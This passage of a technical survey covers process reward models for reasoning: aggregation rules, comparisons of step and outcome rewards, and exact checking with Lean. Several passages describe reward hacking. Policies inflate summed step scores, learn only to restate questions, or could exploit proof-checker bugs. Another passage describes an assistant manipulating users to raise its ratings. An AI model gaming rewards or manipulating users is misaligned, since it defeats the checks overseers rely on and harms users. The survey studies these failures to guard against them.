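The success of TIPS seems to conflict with a result from Khalifa and colleagues, who also kept critiques whenever the final verdict was right. The resulting PRM was much worse than one trained on half as many critiques filtered by step labels. A likely reason for the difference is that a single round of filtering keeps every critique that reached the right verdict by luck, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly compares critiques of the same trace. Khalifa and colleagues also used a much smaller model.

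TIPS improved answer selection only slightly. In best-of-8, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 73.3% on five mathematics datasets after training and 72.8% with only a prompt.

### From step scores to one score

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each of the ten steps in one trace, and 0.95, 0.6 and 0.95 to the three steps in another. Four common aggregation rules give:

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.9 | 0.95, 0.6, 0.95 |
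|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The product and the last step's score rank the second trace higher, while the minimum and the geometric mean rank the first higher. The right method depends on what the scores mean.

If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is valid. For example, ten steps that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have a 35% chance of all being right. But this requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. If the PRM simply tends to score sound steps at 0.9, the product penalises a model for writing out its work. Splitting a step scored 0.9 into two steps with the same score lowers the product to 0.81, although the reasoning is the same.

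If each score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, as with rollout labels, the last step's score is the natural choice for the verdict because it already reflects the earlier steps. Multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. For example, if a mistake lowers the chance of success to 0.5 and the next four steps leave it there, the product of those five scores is about 0.03.

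Taking the minimum step score treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest step, but it gives the same result for one doubtful step as for ten equally doubtful ones. The geometric mean, the T-th root of the product of T scores, removes the product's penalty for length, but a serious error can have little effect on the score of a long trace. One step scored at 0.01 and nineteen at 0.99 still give 0.79.

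The methods above also differ in how they turn step scores into one verdict. Conditional reward modelling uses the product, reasoning state propagation uses the last step, and Yuan and colleagues take the lowest step reward. Adding up the implicit rewards would just give back the outcome reward. ThinkPRM instead ends its critique with the question of whether the solution is correct and uses P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")) as the score. TIPS discards traces that it predicts to be wrong, then picks the remaining one with the highest mean step score.

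### How much the rule matters

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how these rules respond to a missing step. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step that scored below 1 always raises the product, but it raises the geometric mean only if the deleted score was below that mean. But the other scores may fall, because the PRM is now scoring a trace with a gap.

The benchmark uses sets of 32 traces for problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. It pairs each of these two datasets with each of seven step-scoring models, for 14 combinations, or cells. In each test, Zheng deleted a step from one trace, had the model rescore it, and replaced another trace in the set with the shortened version. A flip means that the rule then selected a different trace.

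The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14 cells, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. It also flipped more often than the minimum (by 10.1 points) and the last step (by 12.7 points). In some cases the replaced trace had been the winner, which forces a flip under any rule. Without those cases, the product still flipped 9.9 points more often than the geometric mean, and every remaining flip was to the shortened trace.

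The size of the effect varied greatly between models. On GSM8K, with InternLM2-1.8B, a general reward model that the benchmark adapts to score partial traces, the product flipped in 32.6% of cases and the geometric mean in 5.9%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose documented rule is the product, the rates were 4.0% and 3.2%, and the difference was not significant on either dataset.

A flip may do no harm, because the shortened trace can still have the correct answer. With the Qwen PRM and unedited traces, the product and the geometric mean each selected a trace with the correct answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K questions. On MATH-500, the product did so on 372 questions and the geometric mean on 369, a difference well within chance, although the two rules chose different traces on 216 of the 500 questions.

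Human judgments also favor the geometric mean. Raters compared 200 pairs of traces on which the two rules had disagreed after a deletion. Most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 pairs and the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. These pairs were not a random sample, and the traces differed in length, which may have influenced the raters. In a separate set of 420 pairs from unedited traces, most raters had no preference in 374. The geometric mean therefore seems safer for someone who needs a complete derivation, but there is no evidence that it selects more correct answers.

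## Does rewarding steps work better than rewarding answers?

A reward model's scores can also be used to train the policy, and feedback on every step seems much more informative than a single score at the end. Whether step rewards work better in practice depends on whether the measure is correct answers, sound reasoning traces or the amount of training needed.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. In the most outcome-based version, the only worked solutions the model saw were the five in its prompt. It wrote 96 traces per problem, trained on those with the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. In the most process-based version, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. For each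 version, annotators then looked for mistakes in the traces of 200 problems the model had answered correctly.

| Training | Choice among 96 traces | Wrong answers | Flawed traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

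The two kinds of training led to similar answers, but the model trained on answers alone wrote more flawed traces. The trace figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators have to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Answer-only training needed one to four tokens of labels per question instead of hundreds.

When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitating model further with reinforcement learning, rewards from an ORM led to 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% flawed traces, and rewards from a PRM led to 12.9% and 3.8%. Step labels brought no visible benefit, perhaps because the ORM had already learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They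 warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps more often lead to a good result. The PRM was also trained on only 1,560 annotated traces.

Lightman and colleagues used many more step labels, a stronger model and harder problems. They tested only how well each reward model chose among finished solutions, and did not train the policy on the scores. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over it widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

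The ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and its solutions were sampled at random, while the PRM's were selected to mislead it. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human annotators. They trained reward models on the same solutions labelled in three ways, using the large PRM's verdict on each step, its verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step verdicts worked best at every amount of data, and whole-solution verdicts worked better than the answer check.

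It is not obvious which of the two outcome labels is the fair comparison. Only the large PRM could reject a trace like the baker's. Lightman and colleagues prefer the PRM's whole-solution verdicts because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers. With that baseline, the gap measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is. But someone with an answer key and no trusted PRM has to use the answer check, so the larger gap is the relevant one for them.

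### Why one reward per trace is little to learn from

Reinforcement learning has to work out which steps deserve credit for a result, which is called the credit assignment problem. A common method for reasoning models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes a group of G traces, and a check gives each one a reward rᵢ. The advantage of trace i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

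Training makes every token of a trace more probable if the trace's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one of four traces is correct, its advantage is about 1.73, and the advantage of each of the others is about −0.58.

Suppose a policy gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.8, and one mistake ruins the answer. Then 89% of traces fail, although a failing trace still contains almost eight sound steps on average. GRPO makes those sound steps less probable along with the wrong ones. Sound steps also occur in successful traces, so this evens out, but only over many samples. In 40% of groups of eight, every trace fails, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

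### What answers can teach in theory

The natural conclusion is that learning from outcomes must need far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. They assume that the total reward of a trace is the sum of hidden step rewards, and fit a function that predicts those step rewards so that their sums match the observed totals. If the fitted function then evaluates a new policy, its error is at most about

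H^(3/2) × √(C log M / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of traces, and M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy takes any given step in a given situation more often than the policy that produced the data.

Totals can reveal the value of individual steps. Suppose that two openings in a game, A and B, lead to the same position, and that the game can then end in two ways, C and D. The totals are 0.9 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, 0.7 for B then C and 0.3 for B then D. So A is worth 0.2 more than B, and C is worth 0.4 more than D, although nobody scored individual moves. Errors in the fitted step rewards can't go undetected by cancelling out, because each opening occurs with several endings.

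Written reasoning rarely works like this. A model's position when it writes the next token is the whole text so far, so different openings never lead to the same position. C then depends on ratios between the probabilities of whole traces. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten steps, the whole trace is 1,024 times as probable. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps reduces to coverage of whole traces in the usual token-by-token setting. Step feedback needs the same coverage, so the theorem still gives comparable guarantees for step and answer feedback, but both become very weak.

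The assumption about sums also leaves out much of what people want from process supervision. If the only goal is a correct answer, one can set every step reward except the last to zero, and revealing the step rewards then adds no information beyond the outcome. A human verdict that line 1 of the baker's trace is false is information outside that total, and the theorem does not show that outcomes can replace it.

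The theorem also applies only to data that another policy has already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that gathers its own data as it learns, as in RLVR. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a fixed set of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But outcomes are not always enough. They also construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, d, while about d² samples are enough for a given accuracy if each step has a reward.

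### Rewarding progress

Rollout labels estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues prove that using this estimate as the step's reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose that, given the trace so far, a model would solve the problem 90% of the time. If the policy merely restates the question, the chance of success is still 90%, so the step gets a reward of 0.9, and ten restatements would get a total reward of 9.

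The advantage of a step avoids this, because it is the change in the chance of success:

A(step) = chance of success after the step − chance before it

When each step's reward is the change in the estimated chance of success, a restatement earns 0. Over a whole trace, these rewards add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start. If the estimates are exact, padding therefore gains nothing, and Jia and colleagues prove that maximising these rewards leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome.

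Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use such changes as step rewards, but measure them with a second model, which they call the prover. Each step counts in training with the weight

Q + αA

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the balance. The prover has to differ from the policy, because ordinary outcome training already uses the policy's own advantages implicitly.

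A very strong prover is a bad choice because it succeeds from almost anywhere, so a single step hardly changes its chance of success. One way to build a prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them works. Suppose a step raises the chance of success of a single attempt from 10% to 30%. With four attempts, the chance rises from 34% to 76%, about twice as large an increase. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to almost 100%. A prover weaker than the policy can also be useful. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion policy. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success under strong provers, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned to produce only rephrasings of the question.

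### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

PRMs that judge validity raise a related problem. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is what makes training on PRM scores fail. They replace it with the lowest score still to come, and give zero to every step after the worst one. Here is an invented trace whose third step is wrong:

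| Step | PRM score | Sum from here on | Lowest from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum gives positive values to three of the four steps, even though the trace fails. Adding more harmless steps with good scores would raise the sum, whereas adding a step can never raise the minimum. In a real training example from Cheng and colleagues, training with the sum made the opening remarks about how to proceed more probable and the solution steps less probable, so a policy trained this way learns to think about the problem without solving it.

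Taking the minimum penalises sound steps before the mistake, so it loses some of the precision that made step rewards attractive. Checking the final answer penalises those steps too, and Cheng and colleagues consider this similarity a strength.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as training shifts the policy toward traces unlike those the PRM was trained on. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) list three obstacles to using PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning: steps and their correctness are hard to define, fresh step labels are too expensive to keep the PRM current, and a separate PRM adds a costly training stage. They write that DeepSeek, which trained R1 without PRMs, reached similar conclusions in its report on the model. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they also say that the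 leading models were trained mainly with verifiable outcome rewards and had not shown meaningful progress with step rewards.

Their method, PRIME, gets around these obstacles with the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues, whose scores come from the ratio of two models' token probabilities. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes four traces for each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers or runs tests.
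2. A filter removes problems that are currently too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM trains on the new traces, with only the outcomes as labels.
4. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the PRM's token rewards with the outcome reward.

The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same model, so there is no separate stage for training a PRM. A version that started from a PRM trained in advance on additional rollouts did worse.

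PRIME uses no step labels, so any benefit must come from spreading the credit for known outcomes more usefully over the tokens, rather than from new information about which steps are valid.

### Gains in accuracy and in speed

All three methods reached a given level faster than training on outcomes alone, but the evidence for higher accuracy is less uniform:

| Method | Policies | Accuracy compared with outcome rewards | Training needed |
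|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 9B | More than 7% higher | 5 to 6 times less |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.0% against 36.9% after 240 steps | 2.5 times less |
| Cheng and colleagues, PRM only | Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B and 7B | Comparable | About 30% of the steps |

Such speed-ups are compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which ignores factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The bound above allows the required number of traces to grow with H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps.

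The last column also leaves out some of the computation and human labeling these methods require. Setlur and colleagues needed many rollouts to train their verifier before reinforcement learning started, and Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. PRIME avoids both requirements but must run and update a second model.

PRIME's gain in accuracy may only reflect its gain in speed. At a fixed number of steps, the faster method is ahead even if both would eventually reach the same accuracy. Cui and colleagues continued PRIME to 592 steps, where it averaged 43.9%, but the outcome-only results stop at 240 steps. The average covers seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, and the difference between the methods varies across them, with 5.0 points on MATH-500 and none on AIME 2024.

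Setlur and colleagues have better evidence that step rewards changed which problems the policy could eventually solve. With up to 128 samples per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with progress rewards had more than 7% higher coverage than the one trained with outcome rewards alone. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-trained model had lower coverage than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning. Progress rewards likely help because they can reinforce a good opening in a trace that fails later, so the policy keeps trying a wider range of approaches.

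Cheng and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of reward. With answer checks on just 10% of the problems and PRM scores on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. A small number of reliable answer checks seem able to keep an imperfect PRM from misdirecting the policy's training.

### Using step rewards only when every trace fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, May 2026) does the reverse and uses the answer check by default. It trains with ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and wrong traces, and uses a PRM when all the traces are wrong and GRPO has no signal. Small models often get every trace in a group wrong. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct trace in its group for 45.6% of MATH problems, and one pass through the dataset lowered this only to 39.9%.

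In these failed groups, a step's value is the sum of the PRM scores for that step and all later steps. The method then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, so the policy gains nothing from behavior that raises all the values for a problem by the same amount.

Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These are averages of relative gains, which exaggerate small changes from a low base. On AIME, the larger model improved from 6.67% to 10%, a 50% relative gain from solving one more problem out of 30. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

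The comparisons for the smaller model show which part of the method matters most:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer check | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, with the answer check | 26.6% |
| Product of the PRM's scores instead of the answer check | 10.0% |
| Product of the PRM's scores, only when all traces fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step values on every problem | 21.7% |
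| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Replacing the answer check with the PRM greatly reduced performance, and restricting the PRM to failed groups reversed the loss. VeriGate's method of assigning credit to steps added about one point. An improved version of GRPO without a PRM came within 1.2 points of VeriGate and scored higher on MATH-500 (44.4% against 41.6%). The PRM probably helps on problems the policy cannot yet solve, but this benefit is small compared with the harm it can do elsewhere.

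VeriGate values each step by adding its score to the scores of all later steps, a practice Cheng and colleagues blame for the failure of PRM training. If all ten steps in a trace score 0.9, the first is worth 9 and the last 0.9, so earlier steps look better only because more steps follow them. Still, a simplified VeriGate without this sum averaged only 25.3%. Perhaps the sum does less harm when it applies only to failed groups.

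### Better answers with worse traces

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, July 2026) compared reward types without a PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and used a program to compare each step with the calculations in the reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards gave fixed weights to the process and answer rewards. The second column below covers all 1,319 test questions, and the others cover a sample of 45.

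| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

A ten-point gap between rewarding steps and rewarding answers is large. A model with half a billion parameters often fails on every attempt, so partial credit may especially help it. But the step reward also uses a complete worked solution for each problem, which provides far more information than a final answer.

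According to the abstract, rewarding only steps also led to more valid traces, but in the paper's own results 22% of traces were valid with step rewards, compared with 40% with answer rewards. Steps also matched the reference calculations less often (64% compared with 77%), even though the step reward was given for matching them. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only 45 questions, but they are a reason not to assume that every step reward improves reasoning. This one checked whether numbers matched, and a trace can contain the right numbers while contradicting itself. Adding a 10% weight on the answer gave the best traces, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

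Uesato and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Process feedback improved their model's reasoning traces but hardly changed its answers. Their model was 140 times as large, and it learned from whole human solutions, which show how the steps fit together.

### Where step rewards may still be worth their cost

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Later results mostly support this for mathematics and code. If answers are easy to check and the policy sometimes succeeds, outcome rewards are enough to train it well, and step rewards mainly save time. Step rewards can add more when almost all attempts fail or when the reasoning trace itself must be sound. The 2026 experiments used policies with at most 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how much step rewards would add to today's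 strongest models.

Software agents are a plausible case for step rewards, because a task may take dozens of actions and end in a single result. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the implicit PRM to such tasks, including a simulated web shop and a visual version of Sokoban. The PRM gives a reward to each action, not to each token, and learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. If the rewards of the two attempts add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the first is the better one is

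1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Training adjusts the action rewards until these predictions fit the observed results. The method requires only a comparison of which attempt went better, so it can use partial success, whereas PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. The theory of Jia and colleagues may also fit agents better than written proofs, since different sequences of actions can lead to the same web page or board position.

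Uesato and colleagues give another reason to judge an agent's steps, which has little to do with efficiency. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction might learn to make their preferences easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for that action. This only works if people understand the actions well enough to judge them, which may be difficult in specialised work such as chip design, and if the ratings don't depend on later results. Progress rewards and implicit PRMs take their step scores from outcomes, so an action that manipulates the user into giving a better rating would still earn a high reward.

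## When can a reasoning step be checked exactly?

A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether a step is correct, so a policy that searches or trains against it can get high scores for incorrect steps. For some steps, a program can determine correctness from fixed rules. This check needs no step labels, and its result does not depend on how closely the step resembles training data. But the step must be in a form the program can read, and translating ordinary language into that form is error-prone.

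### How a proof checker judges an inference

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Take the earlier problem in which A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. This Lean proof shows that C follows:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) (a : A) : C := by
  have b : B := h1 a
  exact h2 b
```

The first line names the premises h1, h2 and a, and states the conclusion, C. Lean treats a proof of A → B as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The second line applies h1 to a to get b, a proof of B. The third applies h2 to b to get the required proof of C. Lean checks an inference by checking that each function's input has the correct type.

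The flawed trace in that example inferred C from B and "A implies B". In Lean, its last line would be `exact h1 b`, which Lean rejects because h1 needs a proof of A, but b is a proof of B.

Longer proofs use tactics, which are small programs that construct parts of a proof. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because a separate program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. One tactic, `decide`, settles simple claims by calculation. It fails on the baker's first line, 4 × 12 = 42, and reports that the claim is false. It proves the third line, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, which is true. The bag size of 6 is a fact about the problem, and Lean can use it only if someone has written it into the premises.

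### Bugs in the checker

Lean comes close to never accepting an invalid proof, but its kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a researcher's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on certain definitions. The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

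Bugs in a proof checker matter more when a policy trains on the checker's verdicts, since exploiting a bug would earn the same reward as proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug without being asked to. The Lean Language Reference section *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with several kernels.

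Lean now ships with four additional proof-checking kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its checking rules are consistent if a certain set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche and the official kernel are not fully independent. Still, a false theorem would now be accepted only if it exploited bugs in several programs at once.

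### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A kernel cannot check whether a formal theorem statement matches its author's intended meaning. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this claim is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but rejects any attempted proof of it.

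This mistake would be noticed when every proof attempt failed. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because it can be proved. For instance, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 12 − 30 = 0. If a word problem is translated carelessly, Lean could therefore accept a proof that a baker who has 12 rolls and sells 30 has none left. In the hospital example, a checker could likewise confirm the arithmetic without testing the causal claim.

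As a safeguard, a trusted person can write the statement and let the model supply only the proof. Lean's comparator tool then checks that the submitted theorem, including every definition it uses, exactly matches the trusted one, that the kernels accept the proof, and that the proof relies on no unapproved assumptions. Anthropic used a comparator when a team of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code, but to know what they proved, a reader needs to understand only the short statement in Lean's standard library.

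Other statements take far more work to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of finite symmetries, has a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. A reader could also easily mistake the presence of Lean code for a verified result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

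### The proofs of November 2026

Exact checking now covers frontier mathematics. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s.

The theorem concerns two formulas that differ only in their signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, one can compute the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with n. VP ≠ VNP means that this is impossible for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the proofs hold over all number systems except those where 1 + 1 = 0, in which the determinant and the permanent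 are the same. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no polynomial is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Lean certifies exactly this statement, which is easy to mistake for a stronger one. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why it does not settle P versus NP. Circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a limit on those circuits need not apply to computers.

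Both companies also published a paper in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean check doesn't automatically cover the argument in it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When a model translates a proof into Lean and keeps changing it until it compiles, it may replace a faulty argument with a sound one, so the check shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof is correct.

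They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computable problem, and so translating it faithfully is too. No program can therefore be right about every possible text, but we can infer little from this about how often a good model mistranslates an ordinary one. Aaronson dismisses critics who treat small deviations between the Lean and the prose as refutations. He is right if the question is whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to learn from the written steps, or reward them, needs the correspondence between the two that Bastounis and colleagues find missing.

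### Translating an ordinary solution step by step

Most traces are solutions to ordinary problems and have no formal version. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) introduces MATH-VF to check these. A language model first rewrites the solution in a simple logical notation and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. A critic model then judges each conclusion using SymPy, an algebra program, and the solver Z3. Zhou and Zhang used DeepSeek-V3 for both roles. The system involves no training and therefore no reward, but it can select solutions or send feedback on suspected errors back to the policy.

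The notation allows gaps that a proof assistant would reject. When Zhou and Zhang had the model translate correct solutions into Coq, a system similar to Lean, fewer than 10% passed. That was in 2025, and current models formalize much harder material. On ProcessBench, MATH-VF had an average F1 of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. MATH-VF's scores varied less with difficulty, and it scored slightly higher on one of the two sets of olympiad problems.

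The tools improved selection only modestly. With eight candidate solutions per problem from each of four policies, MATH-VF chose correct answers 0.2 to 1.9 points more often than the same critic without tools. It did better than a majority vote for three of the policies and worse for the fourth. Sending its criticisms back to the policy helped more, raising accuracy 2.3 to 2.6 points above what the policy reached by criticizing itself.

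SymPy and Z3 are exact, but a language model writes the questions for them and interprets the answers. In Zhou and Zhang's own worked example, the premise is

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

and the critic has to decide whether f(x) < 0 implies x² < y. It does not, since with x = 0 and y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² is not less than y. The correct factorization is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y − 1), but the critic works with (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Z3 correctly confirms that x² − y + 1 < 0 implies x² < y, and the critic accepts the false step. The sign may be a misprint in the paper. Even so, a mistake of this kind would get past the solver, which can only judge the formula it receives.

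### Claims in a fixed format

One can avoid translation by training the policy to write its claims where a program can find them. This is the approach of Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, who call it verifiable process supervision. Their main domain is chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces that discuss candidate moves in a set order, including what each move captures, the player's chance of winning after it, and how play might continue. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these claims and compared them with the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The total reward was

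R = R_format + R_answer + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)

where rₖ is the score for one type of claim, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the importance of the reasoning. The weights wₖ shift during training towards the types of claim on which the model still does badly. A false claim about a capture earns nothing, while a win rate close to Stockfish's earns full credit and a more distant one earns less. The answer reward comes from a neural network's estimate of how good the chosen move is, so this part is a prediction.

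The table compares the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, after training on the answer reward alone, and after training on both rewards. A trace is consistent if the chosen move is the one with the highest estimated win rate in that trace.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rate | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
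| Answer reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Answer and claim rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Answer reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Answer and claim rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Answer rewards more than doubled accuracy but made the traces much worse, and most of the Llama model's chosen moves contradicted its own analysis. Claim rewards fixed this but did not improve the choice of moves. "Sound reasoning" still overstates the result, since the win rates remained off by more than 20 points and fewer than 40% of the predicted continuations matched Stockfish's.

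On GSM8K, a much smaller model trained with answer rewards got 76.0% of answers right. Of its arithmetic claims, 65.8% were correct, and 62.1% of its answers agreed with the trace. Adding claim rewards raised these figures to 76.3%, 90.5% and 88.9%. Palandye and colleagues had found that traces got worse when they rewarded only steps that matched a reference solution. Kim and colleagues also rewarded consistency and kept the answer reward, which may explain the difference. Their arithmetic check would still pass two of the baker's three lines.

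### Contracts on the steps of a program

Software agents produce many intermediate results that a program can check at least partly. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Bhat leaves the language model's weights unchanged and builds a program around it from ten kinds of step, such as splitting a request into tasks or choosing a function to call. Each step has a contract that its output must satisfy. For example, before an assistant cancels a customer's flight, a contract can require that the cancellation function exists, the booking number has the right type, and the number appears verbatim in the conversation. The contract cannot check whether the customer wanted to cancel that booking.

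Bhat distinguishes deterministic contracts, which guarantee the property they check, from empirical ones, which catch some bad outputs but don't prove the rest correct. Six of the ten kinds of step include a learned component for judgments such as which function fits a request.

The results of the contract checks serve as the reward and guide a search over possible programs. The search starts from the required output type and works backwards to determine what each earlier step must supply. The tests covered programming (LiveCodeBench v6) and customer-service conversations with tools (τ²-Bench). Models with about 30 billion parameters scored 27.8 points higher on average with this method than with reinforcement learning on the same budget, and 13.6 points higher than much larger frontier models.

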